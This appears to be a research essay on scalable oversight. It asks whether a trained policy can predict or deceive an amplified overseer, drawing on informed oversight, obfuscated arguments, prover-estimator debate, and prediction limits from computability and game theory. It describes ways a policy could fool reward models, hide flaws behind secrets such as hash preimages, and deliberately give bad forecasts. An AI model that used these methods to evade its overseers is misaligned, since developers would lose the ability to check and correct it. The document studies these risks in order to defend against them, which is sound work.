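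A reward model is a compressed version of an overseer, and it becomes less reliable when a policy is optimised against it. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), policies over-optimise learned rewards as training proceeds, reward models pick up irrelevant features such as length, and a single token can fool an AI judge. A policy that searches for outputs with high predicted scores tends to find the ones that the predictor overrates. If a policy used its own internal prediction of the overseer to search for false answers, the same would happen, and some of the answers it picked would fail when the real overseer examined them. This protects developers only if the real overseer does examine them, because a policy whose final score comes from a reward model only has to fool the reward model.

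The reply's other point is that a policy trained in successive rounds is always one round behind its overseer. Let M₁ and M₂ be the models after the first and second rounds. M₂ learns to imitate Amp(M₁), but its own overseer is Amp(M₂), which uses copies of the more capable M₂. In the 2018 experiments, M was always less accurate than Amp(M), which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe as M chasing a moving target.

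Being one round behind matters only when the new copies change the verdict. If Amp(M₁) and Amp(M₂) agree on 98% of outputs, a policy that has learned to predict the first perfectly is wrong about the second only 2% of the time. The gap also tends to shrink as training converges. If M eventually matched Amp(M) on every question, including whether to accept its own outputs, the policy could predict the verdict perfectly within its budget. The policy stays behind only if the overseer keeps getting better answers from many copies than training can teach a single copy to give.

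The reply therefore supports only a weaker version of premise 4, which says that a policy must simulate the overseer. In the weaker version, accurately predicting the verdict on rare false answers that the copies examine closely may take nearly as much work as the deliberation itself. This is plausible when the verdict depends on a long chain of exact steps, as in the odd-or-even vote, but much less plausible when most copies would reach the same conclusion independently or when the evidence they need is missing from everything they can examine.

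## The case that being predicted does no harm if the overseer knows as much

According to the third position, a policy's ability to predict its overseer's verdicts with little computation does no harm if the overseer knows as much as the policy does. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, called the difficulty of keeping an overseer this well informed the *informed oversight* problem.

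### Why approval and value can coincide

As before, U(y) is the real value of an output y, and B(y) is the reward that the overseer gives for it. Let P stand for everything the policy knows when it chooses y, and O for everything the overseer knows when it scores y. Suppose the overseer's reward is its best estimate of the real value:

B(y) = E[U(y) | O].

Here E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and the bar means "given". The policy picks the output with the highest expected reward, E[B(y) | P]. If O includes everything in P, then

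E[B(y) | P] = E[ E[U(y) | O] | P ] = E[U(y) | P].

The last step is the law of iterated expectations. My best guess at what a better-informed person will estimate is simply my own estimate.

For example, a policy might give a cooling design a 70% chance of being safe before the overseer runs one more test. The overseer will put the chance at 90% if the test goes well and at 10% if it goes badly, and the policy gives a 75% probability to the test going well. The policy's expected value for the overseer's estimate is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, the same as its own estimate. If the policy learned in advance that the overseer would say 90%, it should raise its own estimate to 90%, because the overseer's estimate takes account of all the policy's information and more.

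The equation fails when the policy knows something relevant that the overseer doesn't. For example, a policy that has detected a faulty pump might put the chance of safety at 5% but expect the overseer to say 90%.

The overseer doesn't strictly need to know everything, though. It is enough that

E[B(y) − U(y) | P] = 0

for every output the policy could choose. The overseer can then make plenty of mistakes, as long as the policy can't tell which outputs it overrates. A human who always overrates cheerfully worded reports breaks this condition however much they know about pumps, because a policy can learn the bias.

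### What the policy learns on the way to an answer

An overseer can be better than the policy at every task and still lack something the policy knows. The Arbital entry on informed oversight gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has many solutions, and the policy solves it and hands over half of the grid. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds will differ from the policy's, so they don't show whether the policy's half can be completed.

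Christiano's example is plagiarism. Developers ask a policy for an original painting, and it copies an obscure one and changes the colours. The policy knows which painting it started from, but an overseer who sees only the result has to compare it with every painting the policy might have used. If the policy looked the painting up in a database, the overseer may be able to read the log, but if it memorised the painting during training, there is no log. Copies of the policy help in that case, because they have the same parameters and may recognise the painting. They help much less if the policy picked its source at random from ten million paintings and left no record.

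The clearest example uses a *hash function*, which turns any string of zeros and ones into a scrambled string of fixed length. Cryptographers design some, such as SHA-256, to be hard to reverse. Suppose good outputs are strings of the form H(111x), the hash of three ones followed by some string x. The policy picks x at random and computes one hash, and the overseer sees only the result. If x has 100 bits and nothing works better than guessing, a thousand copies that each make a trillion guesses have less than one chance in a quadrillion of finding x.

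This case is easy to repair, because the policy can reveal x for the overseer to check with a single hash. The reverse case, raised in a comment on the Arbital entry, is harder. Suppose strings of the form H(111x) are *bad*, and the policy is supposed to output a random string. A policy that secretly computed H(111x) could prove its output is bad by revealing x, but it has no reason to. An honest policy has no short proof that no such x exists for its string. The overseer therefore has to give both strings the same score. The entry's more realistic example is a picture of a cat that may or may not contain a hidden message.

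The overseer could require the policy to choose its string by a provably random method. But this wouldn't suit most tasks, such as designing a cooling system, because their output shouldn't be random.

### Hiding a flaw can take far less work than finding it

Adding copies multiplies the overseer's computation by n, but finding something can take much more than n times as much computation as hiding it. Each extra bit in x doubles the number of guesses and barely changes the computation needed for the hash, so ten more bits cancel the advantage of a thousand copies. Knowing the sum nC + h, on which the first position relies, therefore doesn't help much in judging whether the overseer can find a flaw that the policy planted.

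Copies have whatever the policy learned in training, but they lack the random choices and intermediate results behind a particular output. Running the policy again doesn't recover these.

Most flaws are much easier to find than this one. A wrong sum in a safety report, for example, takes about as much work to catch as it took to write. The hash example shows that no fixed number of copies is enough in every case, but it doesn't show how often a trained model would come across such a good way to hide a flaw.

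### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

In the hash example, the policy knows the secret. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that arises even when the policy doesn't. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these *obfuscated arguments*.

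Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, and so has no prime factors. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. To identify the false one, the honest debater would have to narrow down where the factors lie, and repeating this at every step would mean factoring the number.

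A general way to build such an argument for a false claim F is to choose a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because the implication fails if A is true and the first assertion fails if A is false. Defending each assertion the same way gives four claims, one of them false, and ten rounds give 1,024 claims, still with only one false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and the person who built the argument doesn't know which it is either.

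Honest arguments can look much the same. In one honest argument about physics, less than half of the tree of subclaims had around 30 entries. The debaters' largest disagreement at the ends of its branches was over whether a probability was roughly 100% or 96%. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. They did not think the RSA example would defeat a debate, because the judge might see that checking the primality proof is much easier than factoring, but the physics arguments contained no such clue.

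This is a problem for the third position. The copies know everything the policy knows, including that the conclusion is false, but they may know it through an intuition built up over many examples, which the human cannot check. Since the human gives the verdict, the copies' knowledge counts towards O only if they can convey it. Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later question the copy about what the statement meant. This stops a debater from changing its definitions during the debate, but the saved copy doesn't know where the flaw is either.

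Earlier theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and suggested that a judge could trust arguments exponentially larger than anything the judge could read. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited, judges can essentially trust only arguments that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Amplification has the same weakness, because a human who breaks a question into subquestions may include some that the model cannot answer.

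### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial answer, which no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question. Another, the estimator, says how likely it thinks each answer is. They then repeat these steps:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
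2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, singly and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate moves on to that subclaim.

The human judges the last claim. The prover earns reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's opening estimate. It can earn more in each round if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous ones, and at the end if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with the human's judgment. In both cases, the prover earns this reward only if it correctly named the direction of the error. The estimator's later rewards are the opposite of the prover's.

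Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance, and gives no chance at all to all four being true. If the prover picks one and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time:

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

The estimator doesn't know where the flaw is, but the prover can't exploit that. This is the weaker condition from the derivation, where the judge's errors do no harm as long as the policy can't predict their direction.

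Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that can hold it to roughly this result. The estimator's computation is not too much greater than the prover's in a theoretical sense, but the bound contains the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and almost 11 billion for ten. Nobody can run the procedure that the proof uses to construct the estimator, because it needs the right answers at every step. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but finding it is left to training.

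The protocol needs two further assumptions for an honest prover to win. The prover must be able to answer correctly every subclaim that comes up, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a majority vote has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of q steps that must all be right has ρ = q, because the errors can add up to qε. The original version defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem that a July 2026 revision corrected.

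The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, the drug studies need about 64 debates, and arguments that depend on ten steps at every level need about 1,000, which is no fewer than picking subclaims at random would take. A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, but an honest prover without a stable argument will also lose.

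In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain summary of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Beth Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the original examples, where the difficulty was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open how often that is the case. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* questions the assumption of independence, which the protocol cannot verify. For example, ten drug studies that all used the same faulty data set provide closer to one study's worth of evidence than ten. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the same protocol, so it also depends on the stability assumption.

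Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both sides have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". He thought a prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar estimator that can see its thoughts or its context. So the protocol handles flaws that neither side can find, but when the prover knows a secret, like x in the hash example, the estimator has to see how the prover arrived at its output.

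There is little evidence yet on whether models can learn to play this game well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator, both starting from a Llama model with one billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models stood in for the human. The players settled into degenerate strategies instead of honest ones. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, not merely to the models' size. I would not put much weight on that diagnosis yet, because the untrained estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability, and Guan and Hou trained it on the accuracy of its probabilities, not on the theory's payoff.

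### Reading the policy's reasoning

The most direct remedy is to show the overseer the policy's working as well as its output. In the hash example, x appears in the working, and one copy can check it immediately. The Arbital entry objects that the overseer must then understand something about how the policy thinks, and says a solution that doesn't depend on this would be preferable. Copies may have an advantage here, since they presumably represent things much as the policy does.

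However, an overseer that reads the policy's working can't find what the policy hasn't represented, so it may miss a sycophantic policy that has no plan to mislead. The derivation doesn't rule out such a policy, because it describes a policy that chooses outputs by its own estimates, whereas training selects policies by the reward itself.

### Rewarding informative explanations

Christiano also suggested having the policy explain each action and adding a bonus to its reward based on how informative the explanation is. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, objected that the two parts of the reward can conflict, because a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action.

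Suppose a policy earns 8 points of approval for an original painting and 1 for its explanation, and 10 for copying a masterpiece without disclosing it. If it discloses the copying, approval drops to zero and it earns only a bonus for disclosure. The policy copies without disclosing it when the bonus is 3, and copies and discloses it to collect the bonus when the bonus is 15. In this example no bonus makes it paint an original, because undisclosed copying always earns 10 and an original earns only 9.

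Saunders proposed scoring the action before the overseer reads its explanation, but using what the overseer learned from all earlier explanations, and rewarding only new information. The first confessed copy would then earn 25 points, but similar copies would earn nothing because the overseer would already know the trick. Since each deception is rewarded only once, the policy has no reason to save one for later if it cares only about its reward in the current episode.

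Saunders admits that this makes training harder, and that the policy may be able to carry out a deception some time before it can explain it. The proposal also fails for deceptions whose explanations do not generalise, such as the hash example, where learning one secret x does not help the overseer find the next.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* suggests making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection when detection is very unlikely. If a random hint exposes a hidden flaw one time in a million, the penalty has to be more than a million times what the policy gains by hiding it. This approach assumes that the policy correctly models the penalty rule. For a 100-bit secret, the policy would never experience the penalty in training, so a penalty it knows only from a description would have to deter it.

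### Equal capability and equal knowledge

An overseer as capable as the policy could do the policy's work about as well itself, so it never has to approve an output it can't follow. It can give the output a low score and use its own answer. Prover-estimator debate treats unstable arguments this way. But some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer that rejects all such actions gives up much of the benefit of a capable policy.

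If the overseer knew as much as the policy, it could score such actions at what the policy itself believes they are worth. The policy could then predict the verdict but would gain nothing by misleading the overseer. More computing power is a poor substitute for this knowledge. In the hash example, one copy that can read the policy's working does better than a thousand copies that see only the finished string.

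In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define the knowledge an overseer would need. A question-answering system is *ascription universal* if, roughly, it is better informed than any particular computation simpler than itself. He believes the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether an idealised version of the assisted human has this property. It may not if some kinds of reasoning work but people fundamentally can't understand them, even in large teams.

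## Whether one bounded agent can compute what another will decide

The argument that a policy can't simulate its overseer rests on the claim that a system with a compute budget of C cannot work out what a larger system will decide. This claim isn't about honesty, and it isn't specific to AI. Philosophers debated a similar claim in the 1960s, and there are theorems about when one program or physical device can predict what another will do.

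### The predictor and the avoider

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a chooser who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong, and cares less about which option they end up with. A poker player deciding whether to bluff can be in this position. The argument also assumes that the chooser is rational, has at least two options, knows everything the predictor knows about them, and has time to work out what that knowledge implies before choosing.

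Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will turn left. The chooser has the same information, reaches the same conclusion, and turns right. So the information either implied something false or implied no particular choice, and either way the predictor could not have used it to get the right answer. The argument holds even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret, because the chooser can reconstruct it.

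Scriven thought a computer could be the chooser, since programming it to defy predictions is simple. He also accepted that a third party might predict the whole interaction, unless the chooser wanted to surprise the third party too. A chooser with only two options can't be sure of surprising more than one predictor, because if two predictors disagree, either choice will match one of their predictions.

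In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument depends on a hidden premise that both the predictor and the chooser, whom they call the *avoider*, can finish their calculations. They agree that the predictor gains nothing by expecting a reversal and reversing the prediction, because the avoider replicates the final prediction and defies it. But if the predictor can't finish, that shows only that this predictor had too little computing power, and if the avoider can't finish, they never learn which prediction to defy. The amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other can do.

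Let p be the number of steps that the predictor can take and a the number that the avoider can take. Suppose each needs one step more than the other has:

p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1.

Together these give p ≥ p + 2, which is impossible. An avoider with 101 steps escapes a predictor with 100, a predictor with 102 catches that avoider, and so on. However many steps one agent has, the other can win by having enough more. Scriven needed something stronger, a single avoider that no predictor could catch.

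The predictor and the avoider could both finish if each had a shortcut. If each needed only ten more steps than half the other's total, 20 steps each would be enough. But then a predictor with perfect information and perfect logic would make a prediction that the avoider went on to falsify. Lewis and Richardson take this as a reason to believe that the two requirements are never compatible. They also consider an avoider who can put off choosing until the calculation is done, however long it takes. If avoiders can do that, so can predictors, and the two would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

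### Which side can run the other

In oversight, the developers set the budgets in advance and give the overseer the larger one. Suppose the policy from the earlier example, which has C = 100 units per answer, is overseen by ten copies of itself and a human whose thinking takes h = 1,000 units. The overseer's deliberation then takes 2,000 units. If each side has to run the other and needs one more unit to use the result, the policy needs 2,001 units and has 100, while the overseer needs 101 and has 2,000, so only the overseer can finish. This remains true however large C becomes, because each copy's budget grows with the policy's.

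The overseer can reproduce everything the policy computed, including any forecast of the overseer's verdict, by running a copy with the same prompt and random numbers. It therefore doesn't need to understand how the policy works.

This is the strongest support for the first position in the exchange, but it depends on a strict idea of prediction. Lewis and Richardson's predictor either completes an exact calculation or resorts to "blind guessing". A policy that has received thousands of verdicts in training can do much better than blind guessing without completing that calculation.

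### A program that contradicts its predictors

Complexity theorists have proved that a machine with more time can solve more problems, and their proof contains an avoider. Since n already stands for the number of copies, let m be the length of an input. Let f(m) be the number of steps that a fast program may take and g(m) the number that a slower one may take. The *diagonal argument* then goes as follows:

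1. A program is a string of symbols, so it can serve as the input to a program, including itself.
2. Define a program D that takes a string x, treats x as a program, and runs it on the input x for at most g(m) steps.
3. If that run ends with the answer 1, D answers 0. Otherwise D answers 1.
4. Suppose that a fast program M, which takes about f(m) steps, always agrees with D. When D runs M, it needs about f(m) log f(m) steps, because running another program involves some bookkeeping. If g grows faster than this, D has time to run M to the end on long enough inputs.
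5. Adding meaningless symbols to the end of M makes it longer without changing what it does. Give D a long enough version of M as its input. D finishes running M and gives the opposite answer, so M does not always agree with D after all.

The name comes from a table that lists every program along the top and every input down the side. D differs from each program at the entry on the diagonal, where that program receives itself as input.

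The result is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 5*, states for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If f and g are time-constructible and f(m) log f(m) = o(g(m)), then

DTIME(f(m)) ⊊ DTIME(g(m)).

DTIME(f(m)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in at most a constant multiple of f(m) steps. The sign ⊊ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left and more. The little-o condition means that the ratio of f(m) log f(m) to g(m) approaches zero as m grows. For example, a machine can solve some problem in m(log m)² steps that no machine can solve in a constant multiple of m steps.

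A function f is *time-constructible* if a machine can compute f(m) within a constant multiple of f(m) steps. Most ordinary functions at least as large as m qualify. The condition matters because, as Bun notes, there is a peculiar function f for which a machine can solve no more problems in 2 to the power f(m) steps than in f(m) steps.

The theorem does not apply if f is the policy's budget and g is the budget of an overseer with a fixed number of copies. DTIME classes are defined only up to a constant factor, so the theorem does not distinguish a budget of 1,000C from a budget of C. To meet the theorem's condition, the number of copies would have to grow with the size of the task, and faster than the logarithm of C. That growth could be slow, since the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, and squaring the trillion only doubles it to 80.

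The trick inside the proof, however, needs only one copy. An overseer can ask a copy of the policy, "Will I accept this report?" and then do the opposite of what the copy predicts. If the copy makes the same prediction as the policy, the policy is wrong every time. This overseer needs barely more computation than C. The policy can't predict this overseer because the overseer can consult its predictor and contradict the prediction, and more copies would make no difference.

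### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that the fast program M must disagree with D on some inputs, but those inputs could be very rare. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 zeros and ones. If M is short enough for the argument to apply at that length, the proof shows that M disagrees with D on one of these strings, the version of M padded to 100 symbols. M could match D on all the rest. Similarly, a policy could fail to predict its overseer on a handful of strange inputs and still predict nearly every verdict on a safety report.

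A contrary overseer would also be useless. It would reject sound cooling systems because the copies expected it to accept them. A useful overseer tries to be right, which makes it easier to predict. For example, a policy that has found the two prime factors of a very large number can check them by multiplying them together. It can then be confident that any competent overseer will accept them, whether that overseer consults one copy or a million. A policy that has worked out the truth needs a separate prediction only for the cases where the overseer gets it wrong.

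An overseer can defy the policy's predictions about which pages it will inspect without deliberately defying predictions about its verdict. It could ask a copy which pages the policy expects it to check, then check some of the others. Choosing pages at random serves the same purpose without running the copy. Either way, the policy would gain less than it expected from hiding a flaw on a page it thought would go unchecked, and the overseer would judge each page as soundly as before.

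### Two computers that try to predict each other

In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* (2000), Wolpert proved a limit on prediction that applies to any physical device that can receive questions about the world and give answers, even if the device is infinitely fast or has human beings as parts.

Roughly, one computer can *predict* another if, for every yes-or-no question about the other's answer, the first has a setting that guarantees it answers correctly. Two computers are *distinguishable* if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other. The theorem is that two distinguishable computers cannot both predict each other.

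To see why, suppose A outputs a and B outputs b, each either 0 or 1. A is set to output whatever B will output, and B is set to output the opposite of whatever A will output. Then A is right only if a = b, and B is right only if b = 1 − a. No pair of bits satisfies both equations. Because the computers are distinguishable, these two settings can occur together, so at least one computer is not guaranteed to be right.

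The theorem allows prediction in one direction. Wolpert constructs a pair of computers in which the first correctly answers every yes-or-no question about the second one's output bit. An assisted overseer nearly matches the first computer if it can run copies of the policy with the same prompt and random numbers. If the overseer can answer every such question about the policy, and the two are distinguishable, the policy cannot answer every such question about the overseer. This supports the first position, but it rules out only perfect prediction on every possible question. The two may also not count as distinguishable if the policy's prompt always fixes how the overseer sets up its copies.

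Approximate prediction is also possible. In the example with A and B, exactly one is wrong every time, so their error rates add to 100%. But if that pair of settings comes up in one case out of a hundred, and both computers are right in all the others, their overall error rates add to 1%. When each tries to match the other's answer, both can be right.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extended the theory and showed that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, the counterpart of a computer that can run any program. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) reviews a further result for devices that are sometimes wrong, which concerns the product of two devices' error probabilities and is similar in form to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

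In the 2017 paper, Wolpert also criticises the standard mathematical treatment of knowledge, in which an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. An agent told the product of two huge primes counts as knowing the primes too, which Wolpert calls absurd. This criticism affects the third position, because its derivation makes the same idealisation when it takes exact averages given everything the overseer knows. A real overseer could have all the policy's information and still be unable to work out what follows from it in time.

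### How much more power a predictor needs

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, considers whether limits on computation could stop one person, Alice, from predicting the choices of another, Bob. He concludes that they could not, because Alice "only needs a bit more computational power than Bob has". For instance, a program that takes m²·⁰⁰⁰¹ steps can simulate any program that takes m² steps.

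This is a point about growth rates. With the bookkeeping from the diagonal argument, simulating m² steps takes about m² log m² steps, and m²·⁰⁰⁰¹ doesn't overtake that until m has more than 50,000 digits. The overhead is much less of a problem in oversight, because running a copy of a model takes the same computation as running the original. The overseer therefore needs only slightly more than C to reproduce the policy's answer. By the same reasoning, a policy with a budget slightly larger than nC + h could reproduce the overseer's deliberation if it had a full description of the human.

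Aaronson thinks the more interesting obstacle is whether Alice can gather enough information about Bob. But even with very little information, Alice may be able to predict Bob better than chance. Aaronson once wrote a program that invited people to press the G and H keys in any order and tried to guess which they would press next. It looked only at which key had tended to follow the same short sequence before, and it regularly guessed right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Key presses are much simpler than verdicts on safety reports, but the program still predicted people's choices with vastly less computation than a brain does, and without reproducing any of the process behind those choices.

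Alice can't always tell Bob her prediction, because he might defy it, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he decides. Developers could test a policy in a similar way, by asking it to forecast the overseer's verdict and withholding the forecast from the overseer until the verdict is given. Accurate forecasts would be strong evidence that the policy can predict its overseer. Inaccurate ones would be weaker evidence that it can't, since a deceptive policy might give bad forecasts on purpose.

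### Agents that include each other in their hypotheses

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that infinite regress does not make it impossible in principle for agents to predict each other. The regress arises because, if I try to predict you while you try to predict me, I seem to need to predict your prediction of my prediction, and so on.

These agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Each starts with a list of hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself and the other agents, and gives each hypothesis a weight that it adjusts as it sees what happens. If the true hypothesis is on the list with a weight above zero, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. By a standard result, the agent's total error is also at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true hypothesis.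 In base 2, this logarithm is about 20 for a weight of one in a million and about 40 for one in a trillion, so the agent's predictions can become accurate fairly quickly even if the true hypothesis starts out looking very unlikely.

The assumption that the truth is on the list is called the *grain of truth*, and it is hard to satisfy when agents reason about each other. Suppose the first agent has a list of policies that the second agent might follow. The second agent's best policy depends on its beliefs about the first, and it may not be on that list. The first agent can add it, but this changes the first agent's beliefs and therefore its own best policy, which may now be missing from the second agent's list. So each agent's list must already contain the policy that is best for the other agent, given the other agent's own list.

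Meulemans and colleagues obtain such lists with an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer can answer. An agent can ask one of their oracles, the *reflective universal inductor*, whether the next symbol in a sequence has a probability above some number. The oracle takes that probability from a weighted mixture of programs, which can themselves consult the oracle. All agents that use it must start from the same weights, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they cannot plan infinitely far ahead. An older device, the reflective oracle, avoids both restrictions, but it may give arbitrary answers about programs that never finish.

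No trained model has an oracle, so this result doesn't show that a policy with a budget of C can predict an assisted overseer. But it does answer the objection that a policy couldn't predict an overseer assisted by copies that are predicting the policy. Probabilities allow consistent predictions where a firm yes or no would be self-defeating. Suppose someone accepts whenever the forecast chance of acceptance is below 50%, rejects whenever it is above 50%, and tosses a coin when it is exactly 50%. A forecast of 50% is then correct, but not very useful.

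In this framework, an agent can also use itself as evidence about others. When two AI systems come from the same base model, what one would do is a good guide to what the other will do. The policy can therefore use itself to predict the copies that assist the overseer, but this works less well for the human, who is less similar to the policy and gives the final verdict.

The convergence result covers only events that actually happen. An agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, never make the change, and so never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their general setting, for any combination of deterministic policies, some set of such beliefs can sustain it. An agent that has answered honestly throughout training may similarly have poor evidence about how its overseer would react to a lie, and may expect the overseer to catch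 every lie or none.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Even with unlimited computation, an observer can't determine how an agent will act in a new situation if its past behaviour is compatible with more than one answer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer. They assume that the agent chooses the action it believes will have the best average result, and that it has learned the true effects of its decisions in a familiar environment. The observer sees what happens there but cannot see the agent's beliefs about what would happen elsewhere.

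In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B. Blood pressure, which takes one of two levels, also affects the outcome. Developers now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that always sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In the existing data, 40% of patients already have that level. Treatment A works for all of them, and B works for half.

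The data don't show what would happen to the other 60% if a drug changed their blood pressure. The system might believe that a treatment would then work for all of them or for none. It could therefore put A's success rate among the new patients anywhere from 40% to 100%, and B's anywhere from 20% to 80%. Models that fit the data disagree about which treatment is better, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

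More generally, let p be the share of familiar cases that already match the new situation, and let s(A) and s(B) be the success rates in those cases. In the simplest version of the theorem, the observer can rule out B exactly when

p × s(A) > p × s(B) + (1 − p).

In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the condition fails. If 90% of patients already had the relevant blood pressure and the success rates stayed the same, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.55. The observer could then be certain that the system would not choose B.

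Watching the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. They loosen if the agent's beliefs are slightly inaccurate, or if it pursues something that only resembles the outcome the observer is measuring. If the agent learns only that something about the environment has changed, but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer cannot rule out any decision.

These bounds apply to a policy that tries to predict its overseer from past verdicts, at least if the overseer roughly fits the assumptions. If the policy has mostly seen verdicts on honest reports, those verdicts may not settle whether the overseer would accept or reject a well-hidden lie. But the bounds concern what an observer can rule out with certainty. The policy could still make a good guess, and that may be enough if the penalty for being caught is small.

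The overseer is better placed to predict the policy, because it can put a copy in a new situation and watch what it does instead of inferring this from past behaviour. The policy can't do the same with the human who judges its reports. Once C is large enough, the copies account for most of the computation in nC + h, but they are also the part of the overseer that the policy can model best. The human may add relatively little computation, but the policy has to learn about the human from past behaviour, which may reveal little about how the human will judge a new kind of lie.

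## How much more computing power a player needs to outguess another

Scriven's predictor wants the prediction and the choice to match, and the avoider wants them to differ. Game theorists study the same conflict in *matching pennies*. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. The guesser wins 1 from the hider if the coins match, and the hider wins 1 from the guesser if they differ.

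This is a *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A hider who always plays heads will lose every round once the guesser notices, so the hider does best to toss the coin. Tossing the coin is a *mixed strategy*, a rule that gives each move a probability. Always playing heads is a *pure strategy*, a rule that fixes the move. Against fair tosses, the guesser wins half the rounds whatever they do, so their average winnings are zero. That average is the *value* of the game, the most the guesser can be sure of getting against a hider who plays well. A guesser who could foresee every move would win 1 per round. Over many rounds, how much more computing power than the hider does the guesser need to raise their average winnings from 0 to 1?

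### Players as small machines

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state has a move, and a table gives the next state for each move the opponent might make. For example, a machine with two states can repeat whatever its opponent played last. The number of states measures memory, since a machine with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ possible states. The time hierarchy theorem is about steps of computation rather than memory.

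Suppose the hider's machine has k states and the guesser's has m. If the guesser knows which machine the hider has chosen, it can win every round with k states by building a copy and playing whatever the copy plays. The hider can protect itself by choosing a machine at random and keeping the choice secret. For example, it could toss a coin k times, write the results into k states, and have the machine repeat that sequence forever. The guesser then has to find out which of 2ᵏ sequences it faces.

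In *Repeated games with finite automata* (1993), Ben-Porath proved that this protection is very strong. As Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, state the result, the value of the long game approaches the value of a single round as k grows, provided that

(log m)/k + (log k)/m → 0.

When the guesser has the larger machine, the first term is the one that matters. If the hider has 1,000 states and the guesser has a billion, that term is only about 0.03, because the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. The guesser gains this little from a machine a million times larger. If m is any fixed power of k, the term shrinks to zero as k grows, so a lasting advantage requires an exponentially larger machine. This is roughly because a machine with m states can hold at most log₂ m bits of information at any moment, so a billion states can hold only about 30 of the hider's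 1,000 coin tosses.

A policy with b bits of memory has k = 2ᵇ states, so ten copies have 10b bits and k¹⁰ states, which is a fixed power of k. If one copy played a long game of matching pennies against ten, neither side could outguess the other, unless the ten knew the random choices the one had made. So the result gives some support to the claim that a policy can't predict its overseer, but only if the overseer behaves like a hider.

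### What it takes to predict every move

Neyman and Spencer worked out how large the guesser's machine has to be. In Neyman's *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, a player *effectively predicts* another if, whatever the payoffs, it can very probably play a best reply in most rounds. Let |I| be the number of moves open to the player with k states, and |J| the number open to the player with m. Effective prediction is possible exactly when, in the limit of large k,

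(log m)/k ≥ min(log |I|, log |J|).

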